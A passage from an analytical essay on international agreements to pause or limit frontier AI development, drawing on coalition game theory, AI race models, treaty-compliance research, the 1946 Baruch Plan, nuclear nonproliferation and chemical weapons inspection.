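| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 |
| 10 | 30 | – |

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the usual test for whether a coalition will last, which is that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. A coalition of three members passes this test. If one left, the other two would each lose 2 by carrying on, so they would stop too, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 12 to 6.

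A coalition of four fails the test because a member that leaves raises its payoff from 6 to 12 while the other three keep to the agreement. Leaving also raises a member's payoff in every larger coalition, from 30 to 36 even when all ten developers have joined. So only three join, and the ten developers get a total of 90 instead of the 300 they would get if all of them joined.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also found, using two models, that when many countries shared a resource, voluntary agreements could do little to improve on what they would achieve without cooperating.

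Full membership can be easier to get when it achieves less. Suppose each developer's compliance were worth only 1.1 to every developer, including itself. All ten would join, because if one left, the other nine would each gain 9.9 but lose 10 by complying, and would abandon the agreement. But with all ten complying, each would be only 1 better off than with no agreement. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) likewise found that the number of countries that could sustain full cooperation depended on the problem. Three were too many for some problems, while as many as 200 could manage it for others.

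A penalty on outsiders, such as a loss of chips or customers, can change the result. If a developer leaves and the coalition continues without it, the developer saves 10 but loses the 4 it gained from its own compliance, so it comes out 6 ahead. Any penalty above 6 removes that gain, whatever the coalition's size, and brings in all ten developers.

Someone has to impose the punishment, though. Barrett notes that deterring a violation with large gains takes a large punishment, which is less believable because it usually harms the punishers more. Payments to reluctant members don't solve this by themselves, because somebody then has to make the others pay.

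The penalty may also depend on how many have already joined. Suppose an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. When there are three members, an outsider gets 9 by staying out and would get 6 by joining, so it stays out. When there are seven, it gets 21 by staying out and would get 22 by joining, so it joins, and the last two outsiders then have even more reason to join. A coalition that stops growing at five members would shrink back to three.

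In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) describe linking trade to a shared benefit in this way as, at best, a coordination game, in which each party wants to join if it expects enough others to join. A coordinating body that set conditions on market access could therefore start without a consensus, but it would need a critical mass of participants.

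Real developers are far from equal. If two of the ten supplied most of the chips and customers, they might be able to impose a penalty above 6 by themselves, while the others could hardly impose one on them. The United States is in roughly the same position as those two.

Barrett argues that a penalty large enough to deter countries from leaving a treaty is also large enough to deter members from cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. This works only if others can detect the cheating. Everyone knows which countries are outside a treaty, but a member could run a data centre in secret, so an AI agreement would still need inspectors even if its penalties had persuaded every country to join.

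### When one developer is enough to cause the harm

In the ten-developer example, each act of compliance reduces the danger by the same amount. For some other dangers, any one developer could cause the whole disaster. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that to about 90%, each would need a 99% chance of complying.

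The result may be too pessimistic because it assumes that developers comply independently. Developers in the same country answer to the same government, so their compliance is likely to be correlated. If every developer were based in the United States or China, and each government had an independent 0.9 chance of making all its developers comply, the chance of full compliance would be 0.81. An agreement between home states could therefore be safer than ten separate company promises, even if a government were no more reliable than a company. But if the agreement failed, it would release several developers at once.

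If one capable developer stays out, the others can still slow down, but only for as long as their lead lasts. If the coalition stops just short of a dangerous capability, the public is safer until the outsider develops it. After that, continuing the pause no longer prevents the dangerous system from existing, and the coalition's members fall behind.

The lead therefore limits how long the coalition can delay development. Given the Institute for Progress's estimate of the lead over China, American developers could stop completely for six and a half months or work at half speed for thirteen, if Chinese developers kept their present speed. If a joint American and Chinese pause lasted a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues thought it might, China's participation would add roughly a year and a half to the delay.

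A leading US company that held out could shorten the coalition's lead far more than a holdout in China could. The lead might be only weeks, unless the US government forced the company to comply.

These estimates, though given in months, are less certain than they appear. Outsiders can compare only the models that companies have released. The follower's speed may also depend on the leader's. If American companies paused, a Chinese developer that learns from their models would have less to copy, but it might also hire engineers or rent chips that those companies no longer needed.

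Open-weight models complicate the estimates further. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with enough chips can run those models and train them further. A coalition worried about misuse by small groups needs to know its lead over the best model anyone can download, while one worried about the next frontier system needs to know its lead over the best outside developer, whose unpublished models may be ahead of its published ones. When the downloadable models come from outside developers, the lead over those models is at least as long as the lead over the developers themselves, but it can disappear as soon as one of them publishes its best model.

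### Where published models of the race differ

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, does not include detection or retaliation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its set-up. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it would lose to a less capable team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, and more safety makes one less likely.

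The teams choose once, so no one could later punish a careless winner. That probably describes a final sprint better than years of successive models. In a sprint, an agreement would need outside enforcement, since the parties could not rely on each other's future behaviour.

The models also differ in who suffers from carelessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety move faster and spend less, but bear the risk themselves. Their rivals therefore have less reason to want an agreement than the rivals in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where one team's accident ruins everyone.

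The three-step model also assumes that every rival knows the payoffs and how capable the others are. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drop the second assumption and study how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety.

The closest published work to the first step is *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms can speed up or slow down whenever they like, with no outside enforcement, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

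The outcome depends on how that risk compares with the profit from racing. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. Between those values, either can persist.

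In the middle range, a firm's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safer and better off. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 by racing immediately. That small difference is enough to make the leader race. A coordinating body could help here without imposing any penalty, by giving each firm a good reason to expect the other to slow down.

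They also account for the delay between building a model internally and releasing it. A firm that can race in secret during this delay gains a lead before anyone can respond. In much of the middle range, pacing therefore holds only if the delay is below a cutoff, much as a larger m undermines the cap in the first step. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. But if the risk is below the lower threshold, pacing fails even if detection is immediate.

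In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can let the follower catch up because the follower fears the same disaster and will then slow down as well. The calculation about the lead over China assumed instead that the outsider carries on regardless. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the outsider believes in the danger. If it does, a temporary pause might lead to a lasting one; otherwise the pause ends once the lead is gone. The model has only two firms, so it also leaves out the third party that benefits from an agreement without joining it.

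Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses firms that can stop only permanently and that suspect their rival might never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster comes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, an early stop becomes possible again. This is a reason to have both sides stop at the same time, under an agreed schedule, rather than rely on one going first.

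*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner's advantage is large enough, rivals will race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. This contradicts the finding in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that high risk is enough to sustain pacing. The results differ mostly because the models treat the winner's advantage differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow gradually with a firm's lead, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes coming second so damaging that waiting loses its value.

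Others doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race and increases the risk for everyone. This would make T in the first step smaller than people assume. If T were below R, a developer would keep the cap even when it could break it unnoticed.

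Industry leaders' statements do not settle this. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it. Their answers show that both men rank R above P, but not whether they would still hold back if their rivals had stopped and could not see them continue.

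### Why states comply with treaties

States comply with most of their treaties most of the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as a sign that deliberate cheating was not the main problem. They argued that states usually fell short because they lacked capacity or the rules were unclear. A government might sign an AI agreement but lack the engineers to inspect its data centres, or might honestly disagree about whether a compute limit covers the further training of an old model. In such cases, technical help and a way to settle disputes would help more than punishment.

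George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. High compliance may therefore show only that the obligations were easy to meet. A treaty that made states give up something valuable would also give them a reason to cheat, so it would need penalties strong enough to deter cheating.

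Climate treaties contain examples of shallow compliance. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, noted that nearly every country had joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and that compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did set limits for richer countries, but Russia's limit was its 1990 level, and its emissions in 2005 were already 29% below that, so it could comply without doing anything.

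Canada did not make the real effort it needed to meet its Kyoto target. The protocol required it to cut emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 25% above it. The limit was clear and Canada is a rich country with capable institutions, so neither ambiguity nor a lack of capacity explains much of the gap. One government ratified the protocol without adopting the policies to meet it, and the next gave up on the target. In 2011, Canada gave notice that it would withdraw.

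Kyoto's penalty would have been easy to escape even if it had been legally binding. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make an extra cut of 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could first negotiate a generous limit for that period, refuse to take part in it, or miss the target again. An AI agreement that punished an oversized training run with a lower limit the next year would have the same weakness, and the developer would already have its model.

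Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute from the same years. In 2002, the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, so it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin.

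That threat was believable because the European Union could take something from the United States without punishing everyone else. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so an injured party can withdraw its side of the bargain. A stable climate, by contrast, benefits every country, including those that do nothing for it. A pause in AI development is like the climate in this way, since its members can't withhold the added safety from a holdout. They can withhold chips and market access, so the trade case is more relevant to the penalties than to the pause itself. The ozone treaty used a similar threat of trade restrictions.

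Barrett thought both sides of the compliance debate had neglected that countries can escape a treaty more simply by leaving or never joining. A treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. Improving one of these often weakens another. For example, after the United States stayed out of Kyoto, Canada and Japan obtained more generous accounting for their forests as a condition of joining, which increased participation but reduced the treaty's effect.

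A laboratory experiment designed to approximate Barrett's assumptions gave very limited support to two of his central predictions, including that the number of cooperating parties does not depend on the size of the group. Governments may behave differently from people playing for small sums, but the result is a reason not to take a figure like three out of ten literally.

### What a review of 224 studies found

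The broadest evidence on treaties comes from a review that the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published in 2022. According to his account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. They statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

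The review found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance, which had consistently positive results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman told policymakers that enforcement mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective. Enforcement was the only feature within negotiators' control that the review found to have this potential.

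This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument better than Chayes and Chayes's. It also fits Barrett's explanation that trade agreements work because each party can withhold something from a violator. But the review also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes, which is roughly what Chayes and Chayes would have expected. A penalty may work partly by showing that the other members take a rule seriously.

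The finding on enforcement is an association, and it could mislead in at least two ways. States choose which treaties to give strong penalties. If they choose the ones they already expect to keep, enforcement will look more effective than it is. If they save penalties for the problems where cheating is most tempting, it will look less effective. The review was also limited to treaties that somebody had evaluated, out of more than 250,000 in all.

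"Enforcement" can cover very different things. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a research protocol apparently written for the same project, listed legal penalties, fines, and "naming and shaming" among the mechanisms to compare. By that definition, an AI body would be enforcing its rules whether it published the names of developers that refuse inspections or cut off their chips. The general finding supports giving an AI body some means of enforcement, but is weak evidence about which means would work on a leading developer or its home state.

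## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a world atomic authority without Soviet agreement

The closest precedent for a world body with a monopoly on a dangerous technology is the atomic energy authority proposed in 1946 by the United States, then the only country with the bomb. Ten of the twelve governments on the UN commission that considered the plan voted for it. The Soviet Union, the state most likely to build the next bomb, abstained, and the authority was never created.

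### Why the planners wanted ownership

In January 1946, a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how an international agency could stop countries from making atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, led the group. The others were three company executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

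In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that they had first tried to make inspection work, but had concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Much of the equipment that produces fuel for power stations can also produce bomb material, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to watch for small diversions from a lawful activity. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked.

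The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job as dreary as inspection. An inspectorate that did no research of its own would also fall behind, and would struggle to find kinds of factory its staff didn't know about. But they thought rivalry was the worst problem. If each nation ran dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and so have a reason to start a secret programme.

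The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run every plant capable of making bomb material, and do its own research on explosives. Nations could carry out less dangerous activities under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult.

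The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the design also relied on supplying nations with "denatured" fuel that they could not use in weapons, but such fuel turned out to be impossible to make.

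The design relied more on warning than on punishment. A seizure would be obvious, and other nations would have time to respond, alone or together. A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this as enforcement through transparency and cooperation, which made the proposal dependent on Soviet goodwill.

### What Baruch added

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but reduced its control over mining, leaving more of it to private industry. He also made two changes that became central to the dispute.

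In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded swift and certain penalties for violators. The UN Charter allowed any of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto sanctions, and he wanted to remove that power in atomic matters. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time for debate.

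The other concerned the transition. The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop production and dispose of its existing bombs only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. An early step would be a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process before giving up much.

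Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to bargain with, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech.

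| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | A survey of raw materials and the creation of the Authority | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Existing American bombs | The United States keeps them until control is working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | Nations keep them |
| Checking | The Authority's staff have free access | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
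| Punishment | International penalties without a veto | Penalties under national law, with any Security Council action subject to a veto |

At a private meeting in July, Gromyko said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet position later softened a little. In October, a scientific adviser warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

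At the end of December, the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko had again asked for an early ban on the bomb. According to a press report from the time, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the majority wanted any ban to be part of a wider control treaty. The Security Council could not adopt the plan over Soviet opposition and sent the question back to the commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that the commission admitted a stalemate in 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

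The ten supporters could not simply go ahead without the Soviet Union. The United States would have handed its plants, and eventually its bombs, to the Authority while its main rival built its own. Most of the other supporters had no bomb programme to give up, so their votes did little to make up for the lack of the Soviet Union's.

### Competing explanations for the failure

The two sides disagreed about the order of steps, which was a serious obstacle on its own. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, notes that Washington wanted agreement on control before it reduced its arsenal, while Moscow wanted a ban before serious negotiations. The American order would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet order would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Two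 equal rivals could have stopped together, but in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had a secret programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think military parity would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

The veto received more attention. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, cites Moscow's unwillingness to give it up. At the time, Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe, like Wallace and Acheson, consider the veto strategically irrelevant because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

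Baruch's clause removing the veto on sanctions probably mattered to Moscow, whatever its value for enforcement. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so a majority vote could have given legal cover to an attack on the Soviet Union. Baruch also oversold the issue to the American public, which left him little room to compromise.

Inspection was a separate problem, because access extensive enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet facilities to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this trade-off between transparency and security a general obstacle to arms control, and doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both sides. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. His concession in November is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since he could have used the veto to limit what the inspectors did.

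The most convincing explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Stalin had already decided to build the bomb. He began a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Holloway finds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely, but cautions that this doesn't mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko had taken part in the events he was recalling, but his account fits the dates of the programme. If he was right, better terms on the veto or the stages would not have produced an agreement.

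There are also good reasons to doubt American sincerity. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration no longer had any hope of agreement, and that both it and Moscow were negotiating for propaganda purposes. After sending most of its troops home, the United States relied on the bomb to deter an invasion of western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless suggest several possible motives for Baruch's changes, including a wish to be more than a "messenger boy" for the consultants, concern about Soviet cheating, and a desire to protect private industry.

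The historian Shane Maddock takes a harsher view in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), where he argues that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". If so, the episode is a poor test of whether a rival would accept a fair offer, because the United States never made one. A fair offer might still have failed, since the evidence about Stalin's programme does not depend on Baruch's motives.

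Wu put more weight on diplomacy. She saw in the negotiations an excessive American reliance on a technical plan and a lack of attention to Soviet needs. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have been enough. They call the failure "overdetermined" and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as less conflict over Europe or, as one historian has speculated, Stalin's death in 1945. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case, whose outcome one large shock might have changed. The record is more useful for understanding the obstacles than for estimating the chances of a similar body today.

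### The attempt to manage without consent

Some Americans wanted to force the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would use atomic bombs against Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow agreed to the plan.

This would have been difficult even with the American monopoly. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had little idea where the Soviet facilities were. Planners expected that even a limited strike would start a general war, in which Soviet troops would overrun much of Europe. The public also did not want another major war.

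The United States also secretly tried to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium to keep it from the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its own low-grade ore. One American war plan assumed that the American monopoly on atomic weapons would probably last until 1956. It lasted until August 1949, close to the four years that two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944.

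Overestimating the lead also made an agreement seem less urgent. Officials who expected many years of superiority had little reason to give up the bomb to avoid an arms race they thought they would win. The same could happen with AI if American officials trusted an optimistic estimate of their lead over China.

### The agency, the treaty and the suppliers

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed the body that became the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on the lessons for AI, calls it "much weaker" than the authority Baruch had proposed. The agency would help countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and research if they accepted checks that they were not diverting that help to weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals.

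The Soviet Union was sceptical of the International Atomic Energy Agency at first, but it joined because it saw opportunities for political influence and scientific exchange and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy. It also supported India and other developing countries in opposing the agency's checks, known as safeguards. The agency thus gained Soviet participation partly by leaving the Soviet bomb programme alone.

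The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain. States that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In exchange, those members gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The two superpowers could agree on this because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the treaty didn't limit how many bombs they could build.

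Membership and inspection under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on each state's consent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992, long after they had built theirs. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

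Joining the treaty did not guarantee compliance either. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member, had run a large secret weapons programme, much of it at sites it had never declared. In 1946, the consultants had worried about this kind of evasion. The agency responded to the discovery in Iraq with a stronger inspection agreement, but each state could choose whether to accept it.

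India's nuclear test of 1974 led to a different kind of control, based on restricting exports. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In 1975, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992, the group's members decided to sell their most sensitive goods to countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if those countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

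The suppliers could refuse a sale without the buyer's consent, but they needed each other's cooperation. Their guidelines are voluntary and they make decisions by consensus, so a single exporter can block a new rule or ignore an existing one. Pakistan got around the controls using stolen European centrifuge designs and parts from private suppliers. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the group exempted India from the condition, even though India's own test had helped inspire it and India still had not joined the treaty.

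Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty and the export controls probably explain part of the difference, as do American security guarantees, the expense of a bomb programme and many countries' lack of interest in one. These partial measures restrained most countries without the bomb, but not the two leading rivals. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

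### How well the case fits AI

Governments controlled the atomic programmes of the 1940s, so an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have covered the people doing the dangerous work. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that private companies lead AI development and would continue it whatever governments did. This underrates what governments can compel companies based in their countries to do. But an authority that owned all frontier AI projects would still have to take valuable businesses from their shareholders, who would lobby hard against it. Baruch altered the plan in favour of private mining even though civilian nuclear power had little proven commercial value in 1946.

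The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme also relied on a scarce physical material. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. An enrichment plant outside the authority's control would have been a clear sign of a violation, but a large data centre would not be, because chips have many lawful uses. To make it one, the authority would have to run all large data centres, including those that do no frontier training.

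A finished model is harder to control than chips or uranium, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Baruch estimated that a government that seized an atomic plant would still need months to produce a bomb. A government that stole a model could run it almost at once if it had enough chips, and nobody could recover every copy. Spreading copies across several countries, as the consultants wanted to do with atomic plants, would therefore create more places to steal the model from.

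AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. The destruction of two cities made the danger of atomic weapons plain and brought radical ideas into official policy within months, while many of the feared accidents with AI remain theoretical or hard to picture. A dramatic demonstration of AI's dangers might help supporters of a coordinating body. The 1945 bombings convinced many scientists and officials that international control was necessary, but they also led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme.

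Zaidi and Dafoe argued that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the rivals of 1946, which may make agreement somewhat easier now. However, they also identified a difference that makes agreement on AI harder. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, additional weapons bring it much less security, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits on their arsenals in the 1970s. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop being worth having, so a government that wants to secure its position before accepting a limit might never feel ready.

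## Chemical and biological weapons: inspection with and without industry support

In the 1990s, governments negotiated two systems for inspecting private plants that could make weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, sends international inspectors into commercial chemical plants every year. A protocol that would have done something similar for biology collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. American chemical companies had helped shape the chemical convention and lobbied for it, while American drug companies had opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. The two cases also differ in several other ways, so they don't by themselves show that an inspectorate for AI would need developers' support.

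### How chemical companies joined the talks

The Biological Weapons Convention came first, in 1972, and had no inspectors. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that armed forces then thought biological weapons too unpredictable to be very attractive on the battlefield. Chemical weapons had a longer record of use in war, and the United States and Britain in particular would not accept an equally simple treaty for them.

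A ban on chemical weapons was hard to verify because many of the ingredients are ordinary commercial products. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. Inspectors would have to enter civilian factories, whose owners worried about their trade secrets.

Some American chemical companies lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam convinced chemical companies that military work could ruin their reputations. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90% of American production capacity, began supporting a global ban in 1978. By then its members no longer made chemical weapons, and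 they thought it wiser to help shape a treaty than to wait for one they might dislike. From 1987, executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials.

In September 1989, a conference in Canberra brought together some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries, including representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production. The manufacturers had previously disagreed about inspections, but after months of private negotiation they issued a joint statement supporting a ban, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported at the time. Manufacturers from developing countries, which feared that a ban would hold back their economies, were the last to agree. An industry group then met regularly in Geneva to advise the diplomats.

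Governments and companies also tested the procedures in working plants. The CBW Events archive lists a 1986 Australian paper on a trial inspection in the chemical industry. Fred Webber, president of the manufacturers' association, later told senators that his members had put the inspection rules through repeated "live-fire tests".

In June 1991, the chemical industry asked for more inspection than governments were willing to accept. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made chemicals with a known military use, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making a chemical weapon or its ingredients, which would spread the burden more evenly and make it harder to cheat in an ordinary factory. The American government liked the idea at first, then worried that it would expose sensitive military sites. Some developing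 countries also wanted to protect their young industries. The final treaty covered more plants than the draft, but fewer than the companies had suggested.

### What the companies obtained

The treaty sorts chemicals into lists called schedules and sets the strictest rules for those with the fewest peaceful uses. The table gives the main terms as the Office of Technology Assessment described them.

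| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Little or none | Low to moderate | High | High |
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene | Many ordinary industrial products |
| Yearly amount a plant must report | 100 grams | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
| Notice of a routine inspection | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
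| Longest routine inspection | Set by agreement | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

There is also a limit on inspections per country. For the last two columns combined, the yearly maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year.

Exemptions reduced the burden further. Refineries, explosives makers and plants that make organic chemicals by biological processes did not have to report. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment expected the rules for Schedule 2 to cover 200 to 300 American plants and those for Schedule 3 about 1,000. Senator Joseph Biden put the numbers at fewer than 35 and about 100 in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of a ratification hearing. The early estimates were rough, so the exemptions may not explain all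 of the difference.

The companies cared most about protecting trade secrets. Plant operators can cover sensitive equipment before inspectors arrive, and a written agreement can specify where inspectors may go and what they may see. The host government can reject individual inspectors in advance. If inspectors ask for something that would reveal a secret, the government and the operators can offer another way to answer the question, an arrangement known as managed access.

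### A routine inspection

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international agency in The Hague. Each member government collects reports from its companies and sends the OPCW a declaration of the past year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes. The OPCW chooses a plant to inspect and notifies the government of the country where the plant is located.

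Government escorts usually arrive before the inspectors. India's national authority, the NACWC, sends a team ahead to help the company prepare, and a member of the plant's staff then briefs the inspectors on what the plant makes and how. The inspectors tour the site and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. They may also take samples, which they normally analyse at the plant. Their instruments can run in a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they can look for a nerve agent without learning the composition of a new pesticide.

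A company that refuses an inspection can't stop it for long. The US Commerce Department told the Senate that it expected most firms to admit inspectors voluntarily, and the government would get a search warrant if one did not. The treaty binds states, and each state has to pass laws that bind its companies. The industry therefore gained its influence during the negotiations and cannot veto individual inspections.

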